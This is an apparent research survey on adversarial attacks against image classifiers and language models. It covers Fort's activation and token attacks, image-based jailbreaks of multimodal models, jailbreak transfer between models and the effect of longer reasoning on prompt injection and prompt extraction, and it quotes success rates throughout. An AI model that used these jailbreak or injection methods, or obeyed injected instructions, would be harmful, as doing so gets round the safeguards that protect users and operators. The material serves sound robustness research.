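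For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundredth of the pixel count and predict that good robustness needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. Multiplying that by their count of 14 million images gives an nd of about 560 million, which is less than the number of parameters in Wang and colleagues' largest robust model. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative, and their prediction is hard to test because it changes so much with the assumed effective dimension.

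The law sets a minimum for L, so it doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth. Ordinary CLIP encoders with up to about a billion parameters had no robustness at 2/255. Size did help adversarially trained models, which fits the law better, and the law may explain why a model needs spare capacity to benefit from that training.

More data also raises the limit. With 300 million distinct images, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run, the limit for their record model would be about 50 instead of 1. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that more images make models more robust, because the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data, and a model that sees most images once or twice has little chance to memorise that noise.

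### Applying the law to text

For text, it isn't clear what d should be. If it is the number of embedding values, it grows with the model. The same 100-token email becomes 51,200 numbers in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 256,000 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The larger model has 40 times the parameters and five times the dimension, so the limit on L would fall by a factor of 2.8, instead of 6.3 if d stayed the same.

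Smoothness may also matter less between embeddings than between pixel values. A classifier's output could change steeply between the embeddings of two words without harm, because no email can contain the vectors in between. A classifier could also be smooth everywhere and still give different answers for two words whose embeddings are far apart.

Bubeck and Sellke note that their proof can use other distances if the data satisfy isoperimetry for those distances. It is an open question whether real text satisfies it for edit distance, or for any distance that tracks meaning.

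The closest discrete result, from *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), is for inputs made of n independent parts. It describes efficient attacks in which the number of changed parts grows more slowly than n, so the share an attacker must change shrinks as inputs get longer. However, words in a sentence are far from independent, and changing even a small share of them can change the right answer.

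### One model attacked through activations and tokens

Fort's experiments avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how much of a language model's output an attacker can dictate. He treats the model as a classifier whose possible answers are all the continuations of a given length. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 50,000 one-token answers and 2.5 billion two-token answers, so he can enlarge the output space by using longer continuations.

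In the activation attack, Fort chose a random text and a random sequence of target tokens. He used 300 steps of gradient-based optimisation to change the activations of the text's first *a* tokens, just after embedding, so that the model would continue with the target. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 values for the word "A" made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem.

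For each attack length a, he found the target length t_max at which the model got half the target tokens right. The relation was close to a straight line:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a$$

The slope κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens the attacker can control through one token's activations. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, t_max was 124 for one attacked token and 910 for eight. Letting the attacker change only half of the values had about the same effect as halving the number of attacked tokens. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) similarly restricts attacks on images to some directions while keeping the model the same.

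To compare models and types of attack, Fort counted bits. Each token's activations consist of d numbers stored with p bits each, so the attacker controls dp bits per attacked token. (Here d is the width of the model, the number of values per token.) Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, so controlling κ of them takes κ log₂V. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits the attacker needs for each output bit:

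$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa\,\log_2 V}$$

The smallest Pythia model has d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,304 and a measured κ of 24.2. Since log₂(50,304) is 15.62,

$$\chi = \frac{512\times 16}{24.2\times 15.62} = \frac{8{,}192}{378} = 21.7$$

The table shows Fort's results for all eight models.

| Model | Parameters | Width d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
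| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Across the Pythia models, κ varies by a factor of 5.3 and χ by only 1.7, so width accounts for much of the difference in control. The clearest exception is Phi-1, which has the same size, width and vocabulary as Phi-1.5 but almost twice the resistance, so something other than dimension must matter, most likely training. The straight line also fits Phi-1 poorly, since attacking four tokens instead of one raised t_max more than sixfold, from 32 to 205.

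Fort ran the token attack only on the smallest Pythia model. The attack replaced tokens at the start of a 40-token text one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the best. It took 11.7 replaced tokens to reach a 50% success rate for a one-token target, 16.7 for a two-token target and 33.4 for a four-token target.

From these results, he gives a token attack multiplier of about 0.12, so an attacker needs about eight input tokens to control one output token. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so the resistance is 1/0.12, or 8.3. The 0.12 is an average of three estimates, and it seems to give the most weight to the least certain one. The usual weighting, which gives the most weight to the most certain estimate, would produce a multiplier of about 0.093 and a resistance of 10.7.

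Per attacked token, the activation attack controlled about 200 times as much output as the token attack. If both had the same resistance, the ratio of bits would predict a factor of about 525. Fort considers this a close match for such a simple theory, and it suggests that much of the gap comes from how many bits the attacker controls. Similarly, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) argues that prompts are less expressive than free vectors because each prompt token must match the embedding of a real word.

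However, the comparison depends heavily on p. Fort thinks models probably do not use all 16 bits of each activation. If only six mattered, the activation resistance would be 8.1, almost the same as the token figure of 8.3. The stability of χ across Pythia sizes is therefore stronger evidence for the theory than the similarity between 21.7 and 8.3.

### An independent check

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) studied text compression in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, but their experiment is very similar to Fort's. They placed one extra vector before a text and optimised it until the model, with its weights fixed, reproduced the text as accurately as possible. The table below shows how many correct tokens the vector added when the text was random words, which the model can't predict on its own. The last column applies Fort's formula to those numbers.

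| Model | Width | Correct tokens added | Resistance by Fort's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 768 | 61 | 12.8 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 77 | 13.6 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 144 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2,048 | 295 | 6.5 |

Within the Pythia family, control again grew almost in proportion to width. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was weak here too, reproducing at most 128 tokens of ordinary text, compared with 160 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Capacity also grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. With 32 vectors, the 160-million-parameter model could reproduce 2,016 tokens.

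The Llama model has the same width as the third Pythia model but allowed twice as much control. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of pretraining, including data, compute and architecture. Resistance therefore varies between language models, and a better-trained model can be easier to control through its activations.

### What constant resistance would imply for larger models

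Rearranging Fort's formula gives a prediction for each kind of attack:

$$\kappa_{\text{activations}} = \frac{dp}{\chi\,\log_2 V} \qquad\qquad \kappa_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{1}{\chi_{\text{tokens}}}$$

The width d appears only in the formula for activations, so an attacker who can only choose tokens would gain nothing from a wider model. According to Kuratov and colleagues, Llama models range from 2,048 values per token at 1 billion parameters to 16,384 at 405 billion. If resistance stayed constant, an attacker who controls one token's activations could dictate eight times as much output from the largest model as from the smallest.

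Fort ran the token attack on only one model, which has 70 million parameters, so the prediction for tokens is an inference from the formula. A test on one model can't show whether token resistance stays near 8 as models grow.

The number of pixels an image classifier takes as input does not grow with its parameter count unless the developers also give larger models larger images, as with EfficientNets. If all the models take images of the same size, an attacker has the same number of input dimensions to work with in each, so input dimension alone predicts no trend with model size. It therefore can't explain why adversarially trained image models become more robust as they get larger. Bubeck and Sellke's law can explain this trend, since it also counts parameters.

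### Control without a perturbation budget

Fort placed no limit on the size of the changes to activations. In the "turtle" example, their sizes ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 8. The linear argument depends on a small ε. Without that limit, an attacker who controls a single input with a non-zero weight could push the output as far as they liked, so they would not need more inputs to flip a label.

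Dimension matters in Fort's experiments for a different reason. To dictate 100 tokens, one perturbation has to satisfy 100 separate requirements, and more adjustable numbers make it possible to satisfy more of them, just as the number of unknowns limits how many equations can hold at once. The linear relationship between a and t_max may therefore reflect this limit and provide little evidence about how a model responds to small changes.

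*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gave a geometric argument that connects the two ideas. A classifier divides its input space into regions, one for each answer. Along a line, an unbroken region can border at most two others, but in a space with many more dimensions than answers, each region can border all the rest. A wrong answer is then usually close in some direction. The argument makes this plausible, but the experiments did not measure the distance to the nearest wrong answer.

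Hitting random targets is much harder than fooling a classifier. A spam filter has only two answers, so changing its decision takes one bit, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 156 bits. At a resistance of 8.3, even one token should usually be enough. Yet ten iterations of GCG, choosing ten tokens, fooled the largest Pythia classifier on less than 20% of film reviews. A longer search would have succeeded more often. The number of bits was the same for every model size, so it can't explain why the attack fooled the smallest model on nearly all the reviews.

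Fort's token search was also weak because it filled each position once and never returned to an earlier choice. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used stronger search methods on three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They added up to ten tokens before a passage from Wikipedia and tried to make the model produce a chosen next token. They succeeded at least 85% of the time for each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, and four added tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

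The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because likely tokens are easier targets than random ones and these models were much larger than Fort's. But they suggest that a resistance of 8.3 is too high. If four tokens were typically enough for a random target, the resistance would be 4, and the gap between tokens and activations would widen again. So the search explanation affects the main evidence for the dimension explanation.

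### Changing robustness while dimension stays fixed

Adversarial training is a more direct test because it can change a model's vulnerability without changing the number of inputs or answers. In an early case, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked handwritten digits. Its error rate under their one-step attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without that training. The adversarially trained network was larger and the attack was weak, but both networks had 784 inputs and ten answers.

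CIFAR-10 gives stronger evidence. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 options, or about 4.1 bits, so an attacker controls roughly 12,600 bits. Choosing among ten labels takes only 3.3 bits. With nearly 4,000 input bits for every output bit, attacks should almost always succeed, and against ordinary classifiers they do. But Bartoldson and colleagues' record model classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial training had a similar effect on the Pythia classifiers, reducing attack success from over 90% to under 5% on several tasks even though the attacker still chose ten tokens. Fort himself expected adversarial training to change χ.

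Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, replace the number of pixels with a dimension that depends on what the network has learned. For each class, they consider all the images that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They estimate the dimension of this region from a sample of such images, using the participation ratio:

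$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

Photographs from a single CIFAR-10 class had a dimension of about 10. For an ordinary network with no robust accuracy, the region of images assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060, nearly the full 3,072. Across 18 networks, this dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust ones. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had dimensions from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. On this view, a fragile network classifies so many meaningless images as cats that almost any picture is close to one of them.

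The same researchers give a simplified geometric model in which the region for a class is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. Even a squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, which is four times the largest l2 change that an 8/255 budget allows, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

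The sampling method may also account for part of the correlation. Each sample started as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and was changed until the network was confident. A slight change is enough for a fragile network, so its samples stay close to the original noise and keep its high dimension. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily small changes affect the network.

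## One multimodal model attacked through pictures and through text

Fort changed a language model's activations directly. Ordinary users can do this indirectly if the model also reads pictures, because it converts each picture into vectors like those it uses for tokens. Researchers can then attack the same language model through pixels and through text. The model's size, training and abilities are nearly the same in both attacks, so a difference in success should come from how the attacker searches for a working input, what kind of change is allowed or how many values the attacker controls.

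### How a picture enters a language model

Developers build many multimodal models from existing parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a set of vectors. A smaller network, the projection, converts these to the same width as the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's text. In MiniGPT-4, an open model, a 224 × 224 pixel picture takes up the same space in the input as 32 text tokens. A question such as "How many dogs are there?" follows as ordinary tokens.

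Every step from the pixels to the answer is continuous, so a white-box attacker can compute a gradient for each pixel value and run PGD, as on an image classifier. The vectors a picture produces don't have to match any token's embedding, so a picture may also put the language model into a state that no typed text could produce.

MiniGPT-4's developers left the weights of its language model, Vicuna, unchanged and trained only part of the connection to the image encoder. LLaVA is a similar model, but its developers also fine-tuned Vicuna, so comparing LLaVA with text-only Vicuna is slightly less exact.

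### Text attacks that missed known failures

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, first used text alone to try to make three language models output a chosen rude phrase of one to three tokens in an otherwise harmless conversation. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens, before or after the user's question, and searched for them with ARCA, which swaps one token at a time, or GBDA, which adjusts token probabilities. The table gives the success rates.

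| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no chat or safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, chat training only | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna, chat and safety training | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna looks robust here, but weak attacks would produce the same numbers. To distinguish robustness from weak attacks, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which they already knew that some text would make the attack succeed.

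The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one and recorded GPT-2's next token. After "Barack", for example, the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but an earlier open bracket can make it close the bracket instead. For each test, they chose a continuation that occurred only about once in a million tries and used the attacks to search for a token sequence that would produce it. Brute force had found at least one such sequence for every test, so an attack that failed had missed a solution that existed.

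| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed a known failure almost 90% of the time, and still missed it more than two thirds of the time with ten times as many tokens. If one prefix in a million works, a million random prefixes would include a working one about 63% of the time, so random guessing would succeed more often than ARCA if the attacker could try that many.

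The test covers rare continuations on one small model, GPT-2, because brute force takes too much compute on larger ones. It doesn't show how often Vicuna can fail. But GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models to attack, so a search that misses known failures there can't establish that Vicuna is robust.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 through pictures, starting from random noise and running PGD for at most 500 steps. Every attack succeeded. The average l2 change was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. These changes are small if pixel values run from 0 to 1, since a 4/255 budget on a 224 × 224 picture then allows an l2 change of up to 6.1.

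Some perturbations may have been too small to remain after the image was saved. Spread evenly over a picture of that size, LLaVA's 0.86 is little more than half of one 8-bit step per value. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* that rounding pixel values to whole numbers could disrupt this kind of attack. Rounding matters more here than for an image classifier with a budget of 8/255.

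Text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, while picture attacks always succeeded against a model that contains Vicuna. Poor search can't explain the whole gap, because the picture attacker controlled about 150,000 pixel values and the text attacker only 30 tokens. The brute-force test is better evidence that text attacks fail because they search poorly, since the attacks in that test had the same texts to search as the method that found the solutions.

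Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could also make safety-trained models misbehave. A few weeks later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, an attack that did this to Vicuna and other chat models. The models hadn't changed, so their apparent robustness had come largely from the weakness of earlier attacks. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) extends the result to an open model with 20 billion parameters, but also finds that crude scoring based on how a reply begins exaggerates GCG's success.

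### Twelve times the computation

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of attack more closely on a MiniGPT-4 model with 13 billion parameters. A picture fills 32 token positions in this model, so they let the text attack use any 32 tokens in the same place. Both attacks ran for 5,000 iterations to minimize the same loss, which was lower when the model was more likely to write sentences from a small abusive set. The text attack, an improved version of HotFlip, used about 12 times as much computation but ended with a higher loss than the picture attack, even when each pixel value could change by at most 16/255.

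The difference was smaller in the text the models wrote. The table shows the share of continuations that an automatic classifier flagged as toxic.

| Input | Flagged continuations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 34.8% |
| Attacked picture, 16/255 | 53.6% |
| Attacked picture, 32/255 | 59.4% |
| Attacked picture, 64/255 | 67.2% |
| Attacked picture, no limit | 66.0% |
| Attacked text, 32 tokens | 54.8% |

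Measured by loss, the text attack did about as well as the most restricted picture attack. But when people judged replies to 40 harmful instructions, that picture attack did better in three of four categories. The loss measures how well each search reached its own target, which is only loosely related to how the model behaves on other requests.

Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theory guarantees pictures an advantage over text, and that better token search might narrow the gap. GCG, which appeared soon afterwards, was a better search method.

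The picture attacker also had far more control than the text attacker, even though both had 32 positions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 32 choices carry about 425 bits. In a 224 × 224 picture, a budget of 16/255 leaves up to 33 options for each color value, or about 759,000 bits in total. Under the dimension explanation, the picture attack should therefore do better even if both searches were perfect.

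### When the picture also becomes tokens

Some newer models, such as Meta's Chameleon, are natively multimodal, meaning they learn from text and pictures together from the start. Chameleon converts a picture into 1,024 vectors, then turns each into a token by replacing it with the nearest entry in a fixed list. This rounding blocks the gradient, so an attacker faces the same difficulty with pictures as with text.

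Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this by training a small network to imitate the conversion without rounding. One version of the network outputs token probabilities and the other outputs embeddings. They put no limit on how far the picture could change, and tested whether attacks made the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon comply with harmful requests.

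| Attack | Success with the imitation in place | Success with the real conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, through token probabilities | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Picture, through embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, 20 text tokens | – | 63.8% |

Without any attack, the rate was 2.5%. The picture attacks used about 2.7 times less computation than GCG and succeeded slightly more often when the imitation replaced the real conversion. But a real user's picture has to go through the real conversion, and GCG succeeded more often in that case, even though it controlled only 20 tokens and the picture controlled 1,024.

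This result supports the search explanation over the dimension explanation, because the attacker with far more tokens did worse once rounding made the gradient unreliable. The picture attacks might improve with a closer imitation, so 47.5% is a lower limit on what they can achieve.

### Pictures that work on only one model

In all these experiments, the attacker could inspect the target model. An attacker without that access can build an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers to the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models that read pictures and write text, searching for pictures that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests.

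The pictures always worked on the model they were built on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Building a picture that worked on eight models at once took about as many steps as building one for a single model, but that picture failed on every model outside the group.

Only models closely related to the attacked one were vulnerable. Three models shared its starting weights and training data but were also trained on some extra data. The picture raised their scores for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the same model scored about 40% with the picture and 30% without. Attacking eight closely related models together produced strong transfer in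 most cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that pictures gave the search too much freedom. A 512 × 512-pixel picture has about 10^1,900,000 possible versions, compared with at most about 10^100 for GCG's 20 tokens, so one picture can exploit separate quirks in all eight models without finding a weakness they share. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report better transfer when they restrict the patterns a picture may contain, which is consistent with this explanation.

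Other studies found that some attack pictures do work on models they weren't built on. Rahmatullaev and colleagues built a picture on three models and found that it also worked on a fourth, LLaVA, but LLaVA was much less safe than the others before any attack. Qi and colleagues' pictures also made two other models write more toxic text.

### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the failures by whether an attack changes the input or a model's internal vectors. Models that learn the same task from similar data give similar answers to the same inputs, so a change to an input often fools several of them. But their internal vectors may be arranged differently, so a change to one model's vectors may not fool another model.

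Suppose two spam filters label every email identically, and each stores its evidence in two internal numbers. The first filter bases its label on the first number, and the second filter bases its label on the second number. Any word that fools one filter when added to an email must also fool the other. But lowering the first number in both filters makes the first filter miss spam and doesn't affect the second filter's labels.

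Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. A model computes

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w contains the weights that turn them into an answer. A second model rotates the internal numbers by a matrix Q and rotates its weights to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T}w$$

The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal numbers, the first model's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. For a fixed l2 size, the strongest attack on the first model points in the direction of w. The share of its effect that reaches the second model is then

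$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|_2^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. For a random rotation, R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and positive and negative values are equally likely. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac{1}{H}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, the second model typically shows about 1/64 (1.6%) of the effect, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. The chance that it shows even 10% is less than three in a billion.

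Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels transferred well between these classifiers, while equally effective changes to internal layers mostly did not. The budgets were very large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about eight times the usual 8/255, and some of the pixel changes may have transferred because they made the picture look like the wrong class.

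For language models, 80 vectors optimised to be placed before a prompt rarely worked on independently developed models of the same width. They did work across 13 closely related versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose internal vectors pointed in almost the same directions. The average cosine similarity between versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independent models.

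Finally, they tested text attacks on 16 multimodal models of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues had used. They built each GCG text on two models and tried it on the other 14, where success ranged from zero to 100%. Success tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. The models all take the same text input, but each puts pictures through its own projection before they reach the language model. When the researchers skipped the projection and optimised the vectors that came after it, their attacks did transfer.

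### Changing what a model sees

Altered pictures can transfer very well between models when the attacker has a different goal. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. They used three open CLIP encoders to find the changes, without querying the target models. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged the target model's description similar enough to a description of the chosen scene. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

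The average across six commercial models was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The altered pictures also cut the models' average accuracy on questions about the original photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

These results can fit Gupta and colleagues' account. Different image encoders take the same pictures as input, and encoders that learn from similar pictures may make the same mistakes. An attacker can make a model identify a picture as a market by fooling only the encoder, but to override the model's refusals, the attacker has to steer the language model through its own projection. When Nie and colleagues magnified their changes to the pictures, they found outlines of objects from the chosen scene, which suggests that the attack used features that many models recognise.

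The quality of the search mattered here too. An earlier attack using the same three encoders averaged 36.2% on ten commercial models, and the new one averaged 77.1%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that building an attack on more models steadily improved transfer, with success above 90% on GPT-4o. Schaeffer and colleagues' failures therefore don't show that picture attacks in general transfer badly.

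### From small models to large ones

Few experiments isolate how model size affects the transfer of attacks. Rando and colleagues came closest for natively multimodal models. They built attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon and tested them on the 30-billion-parameter version and on LLaVA-1.6. The table shows the best result for each kind of attack.

| Attack built on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
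|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Picture | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG text | 6.3% | 41.3% |

Adversarial text transferred better than adversarial pictures, but it worked much better on the unrelated LLaVA-1.6 than on the larger Chameleon-30B. Chameleon-30B refused 98.8% of the requests before any attack, so its tendency to refuse may matter as much as its size. The text results were also inconsistent. When Rando and colleagues built the text using 20 example requests instead of ten, its success rate on LLaVA-1.6 fell to 7.5%, below the rate with no attack.

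Results from other text studies are also uneven. Gupta and colleagues cite an effect of about 24% when Zou and colleagues used text built on Vicuna to attack GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other commercial models of the time. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), text built on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which had weaker safety training, than text built on Qwen did to Llama 3.2. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes transfer between models and families as still weak.

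In theory, transfer could rise or fall with model size. Gupta and colleagues' variance shrinks as models get wider. The largest Llama model is eight times as wide as the smallest, and that increase in width would reduce the typical share that transfers from 2.2% to 0.8%. But some researchers argue that as models grow, their representations become more alike, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that attacks transfer more between models with similar representations.

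The two ideas use different kinds of similarity. The second study measures whether the same prompts are close neighbours in both models. Rotating one model's vectors leaves all the neighbours unchanged, so two large models could score as almost identical and still be immune to attacks built on each other's vectors. Growing similarity of this kind would help attacks on shared text more than attacks on embeddings.

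Attacks on what a picture shows can transfer from small surrogate models to frontier models. The largest of Nie and colleagues' three encoders has the same basic design as the billion-parameter CLIP model that had no robustness at 2/255. Their attacks succeeded on average 77.1% of the time on the ten frontier models and 81.7% on 14 other widely used ones, so the newer and probably larger systems were only slightly harder to fool. Rando and colleagues describe Gemini as natively multimodal, so native multimodality doesn't seem to prevent this kind of transfer.

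A larger source model isn't necessarily better for the attacker. *VEAttack* (2025) found that attacks built on the large, specialised image encoders of two multimodal models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, seldom worked on other models, even with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The paper suggests that these encoders had adapted too closely to their own language models.

A larger model can also be easier to attack through direct queries. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) describes an attack that improves an altered picture by asking the target model to compare versions of it. The attack succeeded 47.4% of the time against the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 21.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model gives comparisons that are more useful for guiding the search.

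## Longer reasoning against text attacks and image attacks

Researchers can vary how long a model reasons without changing its size or training, which allows a cleaner comparison than most studies of model size. Zaremba and colleagues varied reasoning time in two OpenAI text models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and in a version of o1 that accepts images. Longer reasoning defeated many of the text attacks but helped much less against altered images.

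### Arithmetic with a false instruction

In the main text task, the prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two markers and then asks a maths question, such as 72 × 77, whose answer is 5,544. The attacker may write anything between the markers except the closing marker, and tries to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one (5,545), or seven times the correct answer (38,808). Each question has one correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether an attack has succeeded.

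The researchers asked the models for different amounts of reasoning and recorded how much compute they used. They did not train the models against these attacks. They also varied the attacker's effort, in a different way for each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Fills the space with worked examples of the false answer | Number of tokens |
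| Language-model attacker | Has another model write an attack, study the failure and try again | Attempts, up to 25 |
| Soft tokens | Uses gradients to choose embedding vectors that need not match any real token | Number of vectors or search steps |
| Web page | Plants false instructions in a page the model reads to answer a question | Number of instructions |

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but in the many-shot arithmetic tests, the success rate at any fixed level of effort tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate of web-page attacks also fell to zero in most settings. One published chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before answering, shows how an attack can fail. The model considered answering 42, noted that the instruction to do so was between the markers, and then worked out the product.

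### Where longer reasoning did not help

Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as models reasoned for longer. When the attack tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, it failed against models that did very little reasoning, probably because they could not do the extra multiplication. With a little more reasoning, they could do it and the attack succeeded more often, but with even more reasoning they ignored the instruction. Larger models in the Inverse Scaling Prize had likewise become able to follow an embedded command before they could reliably ignore it.

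Longer reasoning also brought little benefit when the rule was unclear. In one test, a language-model attacker kept rewording a harmful request until the target model gave relevant information. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because the reworded request often no longer showed any harmful intent and answering it may have been allowed. If so, the rewording had changed the right answer, so these were not adversarial examples.

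Forty human testers, who did not know which level of reasoning they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview's content rules at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, from 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers took prompts that had succeeded at one level and tried them at others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

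An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. The researchers found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. Asking for more reasoning helped on average. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of typical length, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

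### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also tested longer reasoning, using 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the limit or adding the word "Wait" if it stopped too soon. With the longest budget, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at not revealing a secret phrase in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

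Those scores count only the final answer. When the researchers scored the chain of thought instead, the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Every extra token is another chance to write something the attacker wants. If each token has at least a probability p of doing so, whatever came before it, then over L tokens

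$$\Pr[\text{at least one failure}] \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With p at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reversal matters most when the attacker wants information. A secret that appears in a visible chain of thought has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. An injected instruction in the chain does no harm by itself if the model then ignores it, and Wu and colleagues accept that this part of their result matters less in practice.

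Hiding the reasoning chain does not remove the problem when a model can act while it reasons. The researchers simulated this by letting models call outside software from within the chain. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of one model, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 100% to about 87%.

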